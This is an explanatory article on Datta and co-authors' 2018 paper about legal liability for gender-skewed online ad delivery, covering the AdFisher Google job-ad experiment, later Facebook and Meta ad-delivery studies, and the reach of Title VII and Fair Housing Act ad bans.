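# Anupam Datta and co-authors on legal liability for discriminatory online advertising

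## The 2018 paper and the Google job-ad experiment behind it

US civil rights law forbids job and housing advertisements that indicate a preference for people of one sex or race. Congress wrote those bans in the 1960s, when every reader of a newspaper could see the same ads. Online, software picks the ads for each user. An ad with neutral wording can therefore reach mostly men, and an outsider can seldom tell who caused that.

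In *Discrimination in Online Advertising*, Datta, Datta and colleagues (2018) asked who is liable when online ads discriminate. The paper's five authors are Amit Datta and Anupam Datta of Carnegie Mellon University, Jael Makagon and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, and Michael Carl Tschantz of the International Computer Science Institute. Anupam Datta is a computer scientist who taught at Carnegie Mellon from 2007 to 2022 and now leads AI research at the software company Snowflake, according to its profile page, *Anupam Datta*. The paper examines a real case in which Google showed ads for high-paid jobs far more often to simulated men than to simulated women. The five concluded that nobody appears to have broken the law in that case, chiefly because the federal ban on discriminatory job ads probably does not apply to Google. They argued that the ban on discriminatory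 housing ads is broader, and that a company like Google could be liable under it if its own systems, without instructions from the advertiser, steer ads toward or away from a protected class (a group defined by a trait, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination). The immunity that online services usually have for other people's content might not protect the company.

### The parties and the statutes

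An online ad involves four parties. The advertiser writes the ad and pays for it. A website, such as a newspaper's, has space to sell. The ad platform, a company such as Google or Meta, sells ad space and decides which user sees which ad. The user opens a page and sees the ad. Google fills the space through an auction among advertisers, using predictions of what the user is likely to click.

Two choices shape an ad's audience. The advertiser chooses who should see the ad, which is called targeting, and the platform uses an auction and predictions to select the users who actually see it, which is called delivery. Datta and colleagues use "targeting" for both, which can mislead readers because their argument about liability depends on which company made the choice.

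The legal argument depends on three federal statutes. Section 704(b) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers, employment agencies, labor organizations and joint labor-management committees from publishing job ads that indicate a preference based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Section 804(c) of the Fair Housing Act contains a similar ban for housing ads that is not limited to particular kinds of organization. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prohibits courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided.

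### The experiment of May 2014

The case comes from an earlier study by three of the five authors. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) built a tool called AdFisher to find out how a user's behavior and declared traits affect the ads Google shows. Google's Ad Settings page let users view and edit the gender, age range and interests recorded for them. AdFisher operates Firefox browsers automatically, and they do only what the researchers have programmed. Each browser starts with no history or cookies, so it looks like a new person to Google's systems.

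The researchers signaled gender by changing the gender setting on Google's own page. They could instead have sent browsers to sites popular with men or with women, but those sites also cover other subjects, which would have made it harder to isolate the effect of gender.

1. AdFisher created 1,000 fresh browsers. The researchers' equipment could run only ten at a time, so the browsers ran in 100 blocks of ten, over 45 hours.
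2. Within each block, AdFisher chose at random which browsers would set their gender to female and which to male, half and half.
3. Every browser visited the same 100 job sites, the top entries in the employment category of Alexa, a service that ranked websites by traffic.
4. Once all ten browsers in a block had finished, they went to the website of the *Times of India* and collected the text ads that Google had placed there. The researchers picked this site because it carried more of Google's text ads than the other news sites they considered, five on each page load.

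The browsers collected 43,393 ads, 21,766 for the female browsers and 21,627 for the male ones. Because the supply of ads changes over time, the researchers compared browsers only with others in the same block, which ran at the same time. This kept them from mistaking a change in supply for an effect of gender.

The researchers trained a classifier, a program that predicts a browser's gender setting from the ads it received, rather than deciding in advance which ads to look for. The classifier gives each ad a weight, multiplies it by the number of times the browser received that ad, and adds up the results. A positive total means one gender and a negative total the other. The researchers set the weights using 900 of the browsers and tested the classifier on the remaining 100. Using separate browsers for the test guards against mistaking chance for a real pattern, since some of the hundreds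 of different ads will lean toward one group by accident. The classifier was right for 93% of the 100 test browsers, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

A permutation test measures how easily luck could produce such a score. Suppose that the gender setting had no effect at all. Then "male" and "female" are just stickers on the browsers, and each browser would have received the same ads with the other sticker on it. One can therefore shuffle the stickers within each block, count again how many of the classifier's guesses match, and do this many times over. If the true labels score higher than almost every shuffled set, the assumption of no effect becomes hard to keep. The p-value is the share of shuffles that do at least as well as the truth:

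p = (shuffles scoring at least as high as the true labels) ÷ (all shuffles tried)

AdFisher drew a million shuffles at random because there were far too many to try them all. The researchers then reported a cautious figure for p, the upper end of a 99% confidence interval, which was 0.0000053. This is the value when none of the million shuffles matches the true score. They multiplied it by five because they had run five gender experiments, each of which could have produced a fluke, and they give the adjusted p-value as below 0.00005. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05. Unlike many standard methods, the test also doesn't assume that the observations are independent of one another. That would have been a poor assumption here because all the browsers were drawing on the same advertisers' budgets.

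The classifier's weights show which ads were most useful for telling the groups apart. The two with the greatest weight on the male side came from the Barrett Group, a career coaching firm, and advertised "$200k+" executive jobs. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group, or about 8.6% of all the ads the male browsers received and 1.5% of those the female browsers received. According to the authors' project page, *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising*, the main ad reached 402 of the 500 male browsers and 60 of the 500 female ones, so the gap did not come from a few browsers that were shown the ads many times.

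The other ads on the list fit this pattern less well. An ad about becoming a youth counselor, which is not an executive job, appeared 310 times to male browsers and never to female ones. The strongest indicators of a female browser were ads for a generic job-listing service and a Toyota dealer's parts and service department. The experiment does not show that Google kept well-paid work from women across the board. The troubling result rests almost entirely on one firm's pair of ads, and Datta, Tschantz and Datta acknowledged that it was highly sensitive to changes in how Google served them.

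### The four inconclusive experiments

The other gender experiments, two months later in three cases, gave no significant result.

| Date (2014) | Sites visited first | Ads collected on | Classifier accuracy | p-value before adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 100 job sites | *Times of India* | 93% | 0.0000053 |
| May | None | *Times of India* | 48% | 0.77 |
| July | 100 job sites | *Times of India* | 55% | 0.20 |
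| July | 100 job sites | *Guardian* | 57% | 0.12 |
| July | 100 job sites and the 10 most popular US sites | *Times of India* | 56% | 0.14 |

These results are inconclusive because the method can detect an effect but cannot prove that none exists. Still, the second row shows that the classifier could not tell apart the ads received by browsers that set a gender but visited no job sites, so in May the difference appeared only among browsers that looked like job seekers.

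The third row is an exact repeat of the original experiment, but by then the Barrett Group's ads had nearly vanished. In May its two ads had appeared 2,170 times across both groups. In July one was gone and the other appeared 48 times, always to male browsers. The authors judged this too rare to establish significance and thought a longer run might have succeeded. The difficulty is partly that AdFisher tests whether its classifier can sort 100 browsers not used to train it. The July ad reached 15 browsers in 1,000, so it could help sort perhaps one or two of those 100. A test of that single ad, which the May results had already picked out, would have given much stronger evidence. If the gender setting made no difference, the chance that all 15 browsers fell in the male group is less than one in 30,000. The 2015 report contains no such test, but the repeat supports the original finding rather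 more than its p-value of 0.20 suggests.

The browsers in the experiment all ran on one machine and had no browsing history, and a setting on a web page represented gender. Datta, Tschantz and Datta therefore did not claim that ordinary users saw the same gap, since that would have required a random sample of real users and their behavior. The experiment has also become harder to repeat because, according to *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising*, Google later stopped letting people view or edit their demographics in Ad Settings without signing in.

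### Blame and legality in the authors' 2015 account

Because AdFisher assigned gender at random, the May experiment supports the claim that the gender setting changed the ads. But the researchers could see only the system's inputs and outputs, so they couldn't tell whose decisions led to the change. The advertiser may have asked for men, Google's system may have selected them, or the gap may have come from other advertisers' bids or other users' clicks.

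In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, the three authors wrote that they did not claim anyone had broken a law or policy, and noted that Google's policies allowed it to serve different ads to men and women. Anupam Datta also said that the researchers had no evidence of Google doing anything illegal or violating its own policies, according to *Questioning the Fairness of Targeting Ads Online*, a Carnegie Mellon news release (Spice, 2015).

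They called the result discrimination all the same, but distinguished a descriptive sense of the word from a moral one. In the descriptive sense, discrimination occurs whenever membership of a class changes how a system treats someone, and the experiment had demonstrated that. Many people would accept this in some cases, such as showing men and women different clothing ads. Whether the treatment is unjust is a moral question, which in their view no experiment can settle. They personally thought it was unjust here, because giving men more encouragement to seek coaching for high-paid jobs could widen the pay gap. They added that they would think so even if an algorithm had simply learned that men were more likely to click. Anupam Datta put the point more mildly in remarks to *Technology Review* that *The Independent* reprinted, saying that "kinds of discrimination are beginning to emerge" in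 parts of the ad ecosystem and that this was a concern for society.

They only sketched how they would assign blame, and the sketch depends on facts they did not have. If Google had made it easy for the advertiser to discriminate, they would blame both companies. If the advertiser had selected traits that correlate with gender to get around Google's efforts to prevent discrimination, they would blame the advertiser alone. If Google had decided on its own to show the ad only to men, they would blame Google alone. They pointed out that Google and the advertiser, unlike outside researchers, each had enough information to audit the other with AdFisher.

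Under this sketch, the blame falls on whoever chose to target men or made that choice easy. The sketch is less helpful when nobody chose to target men and the gap emerged from an automated system working as designed, for example to maximize clicks. The authors recognized that possibility and allowed that perhaps no party was at fault. They thought it more likely that Google had "lost control over its massive, automated advertising system" than that it had violated its own policies.

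## How a job ad can come to be shown mostly to men

Who is to blame for the May 2014 gap depends on what caused it, and the experiment could not show the cause. Datta and colleagues therefore sort the possible causes by who supplied the input that led to the gap and by how that input related to gender.

| Who supplied the cause | How it could produce the gap |
|---|---|
| Google alone | Staff program the system to show the ad less often to women, for instance because they think the product appeals to men |
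| The advertiser | The Barrett Group selects men, or selects interests and keywords that track gender, and Google follows the instruction |
| Other advertisers | Rivals in the auction bid more for women, and the coaching ad loses those places |
| Other users | Men and women respond differently to ads, and Google's system learns from their clicks |
| Several parties | Some combination of these |

Datta and his co-authors added that a coding error or a hacker could be responsible. They left the users who received the ads off the list of possible causes, since including them would imply that a woman shares the blame for a skew because she declared her gender.

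The second part of the scheme has four cases. A company can act on gender directly. It can use a proxy, a trait chosen because it correlates with gender, which is called masking. It can choose a trait that it knows correlates with gender, but for another reason, as when a firm looks for high earners because its service is expensive. Or it can use a trait without anyone noticing the correlation. All four can produce the same skew, so an outsider cannot tell from counting ads whether the skew was deliberate.

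The table sorts causes by the source of the input, which is not always the party that acted on it. Google built the auction and the software that predicts clicks, so it has a part in every row, as the authors acknowledge. The table lists other users as the source of a skew learned from clicks, but the authors treat that skew as Google's own choice in their legal analysis.

### Selecting an audience by gender

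The simplest explanation is that the advertiser asked for men. To find out whether Google would have allowed this, the authors posed as advertisers in late 2017 and bought job ads through AdWords, Google's interface for advertisers. Google's review process did not stop the ads. Google showed one 56,497 times, only to women, and another 73,607 times, only to men, according to the authors' slides, which Garg (2021) reproduced in a university lecture, *Discrimination in Platforms*. Google told advertisers to obey the law, but its policy on interest-based ads did not list gender as sensitive information, though it did list race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and religion.

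Datta and his co-authors also tested interests as a proxy for gender, aiming a housing ad at users with certain interests without selecting a gender. AdWords estimated an audience of 1 to 5 billion women and 5 to 10 billion men. These figures are so large that they presumably refer to ad views rather than people. The ad ran for about a day and received more than 23,000 views, 75% of them from men. An advertiser who wanted to hide a preference for men could therefore have targeted by interests alone.

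None of this shows what the Barrett Group did. The 2014 numbers are hard to reconcile with a simple instruction to exclude women, because the company's ads reached some of the female browsers, whereas the authors' male-only test ad never reached a woman. The company could still have targeted by gender, either by bidding more for men or by running several campaigns with different audiences. Outright exclusion better fits the youth counselor ad, which went only to male browsers.

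### The Barrett Group's explanation

The Barrett Group denied that it had targeted by gender. Its president, Waffles Pi Natusch, told the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* that he was not sure how the ads had ended up being shown so heavily to men, but that some of the company's preferences might have led Google's algorithms to do this. The company generally looked for people over 45 with executive experience who earned more than $100,000 a year, according to *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising*.

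Among real people, those criteria favor men because, as Datta and colleagues pointed out, men earn more on average and women ran only 4% of Fortune 500 companies in 2016. They recognized that the company might have picked the criteria to hide an intent to target men, but thought this less of a worry if the criteria were part of a broader set. A firm that sells career advice to executives has an obvious commercial reason to target them.

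But the simulated users had no careers and all behaved alike, so anything Google inferred from their behavior about age, income or work experience should have been the same for both groups.

The Barrett Group's account therefore needs an extra step. Google's system could have learned from real users that men who visit job sites are more often well-paid executives, and then applied that correlation to browsers for which it had almost no other information. The authors allowed for this possibility. If so, the company told the truth about its criteria, but Google's system turned them into a preference for men. In that case, the gap could also have been smaller for real users, because a woman who had spent years reading about corporate finance would have given Google better evidence than her gender.

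### How an equal bid can reach only men

Google told one journalist that advertisers can choose the audience they want, within its policies. It suggested to the *Post-Gazette* that women might have seen a greater variety of ads because advertisers generally target women more. Under the second explanation, the cause is the auction, where an advertiser can treat men and women identically and still reach only men.

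Suppose Google ranks each ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid per click by the predicted chance of a click, which gives roughly what Google can expect to earn by showing the ad once. The coaching firm bids $2.00 per click for every user and faces one rival. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Viewer | Coaching ad | Rival ad | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival bids more for women | Man | $2.00 × 1% = 2.0 cents | $1.50 × 1% = 1.5 cents | Coaching ad |
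| Rival bids more for women | Woman | $2.00 × 1% = 2.0 cents | $2.50 × 1% = 2.5 cents | Rival ad |
| Google predicts more clicks from men | Man | $2.00 × 1.2% = 2.4 cents | $1.80 × 1% = 1.8 cents | Coaching ad |
| Google predicts more clicks from women on the rival than on the coaching ad | Woman | $2.00 × 0.8% = 1.6 cents | $1.80 × 1% = 1.8 cents | Rival ad |

In the first pair of auctions, men and women are equally interested in coaching, but a rival, such as a clothing store, bids more to reach women. In the second pair, the rival bids the same for both sexes, and the coaching ad loses among women only because Google expects fewer of them to click on it. Either way, a modest difference means that no women see the ad, because the losing ad in an auction isn't shown. With many rivals whose bids change from page to page, the ad would reach some women, and the result would look more like the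 lopsided counts of 2014.

The coaching firm could restore the balance by bidding more than $2.50 for women in the first situation, or more than $2.25 in the second. But it would have to know its rivals' bids and Google's predictions, which it doesn't know in a real-time auction. It would also have to set its bids by gender.

Datta and co-authors worried that a system that learns from clicks could let past inequality limit who hears about future jobs. If few women hold executive posts, women may pass over ads for executive jobs, and the system will then stop showing such ads even to the women who want them.

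Google's explanation is compatible with the experiment, because a rival's higher bid for women would apply to any browser set to female. But if advertisers in general paid more to show ads to women, the ads should also have differed between male and female browsers that visited no job sites, and the researchers found no significant difference there. That result is inconclusive and therefore weak evidence, but it suggests that any premium for women was concentrated among apparent job seekers.

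### Evidence from later ad tests

Researchers who buy ads themselves know what the advertiser asked for, so they can rule out causes that Datta, Tschantz and Datta could not. Most studies of this kind concern Facebook, so they can show that a mechanism exists but not that it operated at Google in 2014.

The best evidence for the effect of rivals' bids comes from Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), who studied a Facebook ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that ran in 191 countries. The advertiser intended the ad to be gender-neutral, but men saw it more often. Among people aged 25 to 34, Facebook showed it 662,996 times to men and 495,996 times to women. Women's lack of interest cannot explain the gap, because women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it in every age group (0.15% against 0.13% among those aged 25 to 34). In an earlier version of the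 study, *Algorithmic Bias*, Lambrecht and Tucker also compared countries using World Bank data on women's education, employment and general inequality, and found that none of these predicted the skew. They argue that younger women are a prized audience and cost more to reach, so a system that spends the budget efficiently buys more views from men.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) found a different mechanism, in which an ad's content affects who Facebook shows it to. They ran pairs of Facebook ads with the same targeting but different content. The audience was 85% men for an ad with stereotypically male content and 5% men for its stereotypically female counterpart. The image accounted for most of the difference. The skew was present from the start of each campaign and stayed constant, so Facebook's system cannot simply have been reacting to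 early clicks on the ad.

They then made the images almost entirely transparent, so that a person would see a blank square but software could still read the picture from the data. Facebook delivered the invisible "male" and "female" images to much the same audiences as the visible versions. Users cannot have responded to pictures they couldn't see, so a machine must have classified the images and predicted who would want them. Under the 2018 scheme, the cause still begins with other users' behavior, but the system had learned from earlier ads and applied what it learned to a new ad before anyone had responded to it.

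Journalists found the same pattern when they bought ads for real occupations in France, Germany, Poland, Switzerland and Spain. Facebook showed an ad for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women, as AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* reports, and showed ads for childcare workers almost exclusively to women. The effect also appeared on Google, though possibly to a lesser extent, according to Journalismfund.eu's *Automated discrimination*.

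A platform might answer that more men than women are qualified to drive trucks, and that its system finds the qualified people. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test to separate the effect of qualifications from other causes of a skewed audience. They bought pairs of ads for jobs that require the same qualifications but in practice employ different proportions of men and women. One pair, described in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Since anyone qualified for one job is qualified for the other, differences in qualifications should affect both ads equally. Facebook still showed them to different proportions of men and women. This weakens the platform's defense, at least for jobs of this kind.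 Differences in qualifications are harder to rule out for executive coaching, because the Barrett Group was looking for experience that fewer women had.

### Limits on targeting since 2019

Platforms first restricted what advertisers could select. From October 19, 2020, Google stopped letting them target ads for housing, jobs and credit by gender, age, parental status, marital status or ZIP code. The change applied in the United States and Canada and came about a year after a similar move by Facebook, as AdExchanger's *Google To Ban Discriminatory Targeting For Housing, Employment And Credit Ads* reported. The rule covers the kind of job ads the authors bought in 2017. At first, advertisers could still exclude users whose gender Google listed as unknown, which could shut out nonbinary people. A Google spokesman acknowledged this to The Markup in *Google Has Been Allowing Advertisers to Exclude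 Nonbinary People* (2021) and said the company was working on a change.

These rules deal with only part of one row of the table. They don't change rivals' bids or click predictions, and they take away the advertiser's crudest remedy, which was to buy a separate campaign for women. Advertisers can also still choose their audience by gender indirectly. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova (2023) searched Facebook's public ad library and found job advertisers running many campaigns whose images showed people of only one apparent gender. They argued that picturing only men comes close to targeting men, because Facebook's system uses an ad's images in deciding who sees it. The 2018 scheme has no separate place for this. Datta and his co-authors treated the wording of the ads as neutral and looked for the cause in audience settings, bids and clicks.

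### Meta's attempt to correct delivery

Meta, Facebook's owner, changed how it delivers some ads after the US Justice Department sued it on June 21, 2022. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits, including race and sex, to select who would receive housing ads. A court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for housing ads, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

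The system compares two sets of shares. The eligible share is a group's portion of all the ad views that users who fit the advertiser's criteria received, from any advertiser, over the previous 30 days. The delivery share is the group's portion of the views of this particular ad. Variance is half the sum of the gaps between them:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivery share|

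If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men get 40% of the ad's views and women get 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Moving a tenth of all views from women to men would make the actual audience match the eligible one.

Meta ranks ads much as in the invented auction above, except that it adds a score for the ad's quality to the product of bid and predicted response. When the makeup of an ad's audience drifts from that of the people eligible to see it, the system applies a multiplier to raise or lower the bid and reduce the difference. In effect, Meta makes the correction that the coaching firm could not make itself. Under the settlement, variance by gender must stay below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and variance by estimated race must stay below 10% for 81% of them.

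Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside Meta. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, each ad for one day on a $20 budget, and switched the system on for one ad in each pair by declaring it a housing ad. None of the ads was about housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads and one ad in each pair had to go undeclared. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

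In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that the system had adjusted. Those ads were bound to look fairly close to their own average. However, the ads included one for a hair product and one for golf, which the researchers expected to lean toward opposite groups, and the system brought both near the same racial mix. The gender result is less informative because variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs.

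Ads corrected by the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, both groups saw it less than they would have without the system. The settlement permits this because it sets a target for proportions but not for the number of people reached. It also counts views rather than viewers, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would be treated as perfectly balanced. Imana and colleagues found that dividing the advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's method did, and at a lower cost.

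The system had much less effect on job ads. When the researchers reran the hair product ad and declared it an employment or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, compared with 60–65% with no declaration and 43–44% when they declared it a housing ad. Its variance stayed above the 10% limit that Meta must meet for housing ads. The test used a single ad and measured race, so it cannot establish how the system handles gender in job ads. But it gives no reason to assume that Meta's voluntary extension of the system to job ads matches what the court required for housing.

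The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight of Meta would last through June 27, 2026. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, had issued five reports on Meta's compliance by the end of 2024. Imana and colleagues noted that Guidehouse relied on figures from Meta and ran no test ads of its own. The latest entry on the Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025) is dated January 24, 2025, so it does not show whether Meta has kept the system running since the oversight period ended.

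## Whom the bans on discriminatory job and housing ads cover

Whether showing an ad to a skewed audience breaks federal law depends first on who published the ad. Section 704(b), which covers job ads, applies only to the organizations it lists. Section 804(c), which covers housing ads and appears in the U.S. Code under *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*, has no such list.

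| | Job ads: Section 704(b) | Housing ads: Section 804(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Employers, labor organizations, employment agencies, joint labor-management committees | Anyone |
| Forbidden act | Printing or publishing the ad, or causing someone else to | Making, printing or publishing the ad, or causing someone else to |
| Ads covered | Ads for work with that employer, referral by that agency, or membership or training with that union or committee | Ads for the sale or rental of a dwelling |
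| Traits | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | The same, plus handicap and familial status |
| Exception | Religion, sex or national origin is a genuine requirement of the job | None for small landlords |

An employer violates Section 704(b), the job-ad ban, only through ads for jobs with that employer. Google is therefore not liable for another company's job ads merely because it is an employer.

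The Fourth Circuit noted the difference between the two bans as early as 1972, in *United States v. Hunter*. Bill Hunter's weekly newspaper in Maryland had twice carried an ad for a furnished apartment in a "white home". On appeal, Hunter argued that the housing ban did not apply to newspapers, citing a California ruling that the job-ad ban did not. The court rejected the comparison because Congress had listed the persons bound by the job-ad ban, whereas the housing ban applied to "anyone" who printed or published an illegal ad. Even small landlords whom the Fair Housing Act allowed to choose tenants by race could not advertise a racial preference.

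On this reasoning an ad platform that publishes housing ads is in the same position as Hunter's newspaper, unless Section 230 protects it.

### How an ad indicates a preference

Under both statutes, an ad is unlawful if it indicates a preference, and courts ask how an ordinary reader would understand it. The judges in *Hunter* thought an ordinary reader would take "white home" to mean that the landlord wanted white tenants, although the phrase does not literally exclude anyone. Pictures can also indicate a preference. Datta and colleagues cite *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), in which another appeals court reasoned that housing ads with only white models may discourage Black readers.

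The advertiser's motive does not matter because the test concerns the reader. Datta and his co-authors, following a law review article on the housing ban, describe the standard as essentially strict liability, meaning liability without fault. For job ads they rely on the Fifth Circuit's *Capaci v. Katz & Besthoff, Inc* (1983), a Title VII suit against a New Orleans drugstore company, according to the case database Leagle (1983). The employee who placed the company's ads had no policy of excluding women. According to the passage they quote, she wanted the best response, so she wrote and placed each ad for whichever sex she had found more likely to want the job. The court still found a violation.

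That employee did roughly what a click-predicting system does automatically. If her reason was no defense, an employer could hardly defend a male audience for a job ad by pointing out that men were more likely to click.

An ad's position can also indicate a preference. Newspapers used to sort job ads into columns headed "Male" and "Female". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, ruled in 1965 that employers could use such columns, and the National Organization for Women protested, as Voss (2019) recounts in *Help Wanted*. The EEOC later reversed itself. Under its rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), placing an ad in a column for one sex counts as expressing a preference. In *Hailes v. United Air Lines* (1972), a man sued over an ad for stewardesses in a "Help Wanted-Females" column, and the Fifth Circuit found that the placement violated Title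 VII.

Some of the other cases on placement that Datta and his co-authors cite support them less directly than the paper suggests. In *Pittsburgh Press Co. v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), the US Supreme Court upheld an order against a newspaper's sex-segregated columns, but the order enforced a city ordinance, not Title VII.

The paper's main text also presents *United States v. City of Warren* as a Fair Housing Act case, though a footnote correctly describes it as a Title VII case. The Justice Department sued the Michigan city under Title VII in 1986, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Warren had advertised police and firefighter jobs in publications from its own county but in no Detroit newspaper, and none of the 182 people who applied to be firefighters in August 1985 were Black, according to the opinion on Justia. A judge who wrote separately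 described the majority's ruling as one of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harmed one group, whatever its purpose, according to the text on Cetient. The case shows that an employer can be liable for where it advertises, but not that the choice of newspaper indicates a preference under Section 704(b).

The most direct authority is a US Department of Housing and Urban Development rule that forbids choosing media or locations that deny information about homes to part of the housing market "because of" a protected trait. The rule covers only housing, and its wording suggests that the trait must be a reason for the choice. A landlord who tells a platform not to show an ad to women clearly meets that condition, but one who loses the auctions to show it to them may not.

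### Ads that hide whom they exclude

A woman reading a newspaper in the 1960s could see that a job was listed under "Male". Online, a woman who is not shown the ad cannot see that she was excluded, and a man who sees it has no reason to suppose that women do not. It is therefore hard to find an ordinary reader to whom the ad indicates a preference. The reasoning in *Hunter* makes the problem worse. The judges thought publishers could easily recognize unlawful ads because advertisers who place them want readers to know whom they will reject, but an advertiser who uses audience settings tells only the platform.

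Datta and his co-authors answer that a user might click the "about this ad" symbol, or find gender recorded in Ad Settings, and conclude that gender explains the ad. They admit that this argument may cover too many ads, since a user could draw the same conclusion about an ad that Google shows to everybody. They also argue that experiments like AdFisher's reveal the preference. But a statistical test on 1,000 automated browsers is very different from an ordinary reader's impression of an ad.

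Their better argument is that withholding a job ad from women harms them more than printing it in the men's column, which they could at least read. It would therefore be odd if an employer could escape the ban by hiding the heading and withholding the ad as well. This is a persuasive reading of what Congress wanted to stop, but it shifts the test from what a reader would understand from the ad to who received it.

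Federal agencies have accepted that step. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi (2022) collect the agencies' statements in *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a discrimination charge filed with the EEOC. The Justice Department told a court in 2018 that a targeted housing ad can violate Section 804(c) if the targeting uses a protected trait. In 2019 the EEOC found that employers had violated Title VII by limiting the audience for Facebook job ads to men.

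These views come from enforcement agencies, not courts, and concerned advertisers who had selected an audience by a protected trait. The Justice Department extended the argument to ad delivery in its 2022 suit against Meta, but the parties settled within days. The position of Datta and his co-authors is therefore fairly strong where someone uses sex to choose the audience, and much less certain where a gap between the men and women who see an ad results from bids that nobody set with sex in mind.

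### Whether the coaching firm or Google is an employment agency

Even if the Barrett Group's ads indicated a preference for men, Section 704(b) applies only if the firm or Google belongs to one of the listed categories. The only plausible category is employment agency, which Title VII defines as a person who regularly undertakes, with or without pay, to procure workers for an employer or job opportunities for workers.

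Datta and his co-authors thought the Barrett Group was probably not an agency, because it describes itself as a coaching service and doesn't appear to promise work at particular firms. The *Employment Agencies* section of the EEOC's compliance manual makes this a little less certain, because under it an agency need not deal with particular employers or succeed in placing anyone. The section cites a New York ruling, under a state law modeled on Title VII, against a teacher who held weekly job-hunting meetings for male graduates. His advice on interviews and letters resembled coaching, but he also passed on job leads. It would matter whether the Barrett Group passed on leads too, and an ad for "$200k+ Jobs" might well lead a reader to expect them.

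Datta and his co-authors give a weak reason for excluding Google. They point out that specialized services such as LinkedIn and Monster.com exist, but that is little evidence of what Google itself does. The California case that Hunter cited better supports their conclusion. In *Brush v. San Francisco Newspaper Printing Company* (Northern District of California, 1970), an unemployed woman sued the publisher of the city's main newspapers over "Men" and "Women" job listings. Advertisers chose the listing and could pick a neutral one. The judge held that printing job ads no more puts a newspaper in the employment business than printing car ads puts it in the used-car business. He also relied on a memorandum in which the two senators who managed the bill wrote that the ban did not extend to newspapers. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the decision in 1972.

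The comparison fits because Google sells ads for every kind of product. On these facts, Datta and co-authors found no apparent violation of Title VII by either company.

### Two possible ways to reach a platform

The authors leave open two ways around the list. One comes from a footnote, where they write that courts and the EEOC eventually prohibited newspapers from running sex-segregated job ads even though Section 704(b) does not mention newspapers. If that were right, a court might extend the ban to Google in the same way.

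The history of Title VII mostly suggests that it does not cover newspapers that publish employers' discriminatory job ads. The EEOC's general counsel wrote in 1965 that a newspaper is not an employment agency, then argued the opposite in support of the plaintiff in *Brush*. After the plaintiff lost, the EEOC adopted the court's view in its manual.

One exception is *Morrow v. Mississippi Publishers Corp.* (1972), in which a federal trial court held that a newspaper can be an employment agency if it takes an active part in classifying job ads. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi write that the newspaper had set up separate columns and followed advertisers' choices between them. The San Francisco papers in *Brush* had done much the same, so the two rulings are hard to reconcile, and an appeals court backed *Brush*. Still, the EEOC manual cites *Morrow* and exempts a newspaper only to the extent that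 it does not control or actively classify ads. A platform that shows a job ad to men because of its own predictions does more classifying than the newspapers in either case did.

Datta and co-authors' other route to liability is state law. California, New York and Pennsylvania forbid any person to aid, abet, incite, compel or coerce discrimination in employment. Laws of this kind explain much of the history that they attribute to Section 704(b) in the footnote. The Pittsburgh ordinance prohibited anyone, not just employers and agencies, from aiding an unlawful employment practice. A Connecticut court held in *Evening Sentinel v. National Organization for Women* that a newspaper is not an employment agency but may still break state law by aiding discrimination, according to the list of later decisions in vLex's *Brush v. San Francisco Newspaper Printing Co*.

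But a company can be liable for aiding a violation only if a violation occurred. If the Barrett Group was not an employer or agency for these ads, Google did not aid a violation, unless a state defines those terms more broadly. An aiding claim is strongest when a covered employer asks for an audience of men. If the employer asks to reach everyone and the platform's delivery leaves women out, a court would have to find that the employer unintentionally broke the law before it could hold the platform liable for helping.

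### Duties without control

The federal ban, Section 704(b), has a similar fault. It prohibits an employer from publishing an ad that indicates a preference for men, whatever the employer's intentions. But the platform can control the ad's delivery and the employer cannot, and Section 704(b) probably doesn't apply to the platform.

Leaving newspapers out made sense because Title VII lets an employer ask for one sex when the job genuinely requires it, and, as the judge in *Brush* pointed out, a newspaper usually cannot tell from the ad whether it does. The newspaper would have had to question every advertiser. That reason does not apply to ad delivery, because a platform needs no information from the employer to discover that its own system is sending an ad mostly to men.

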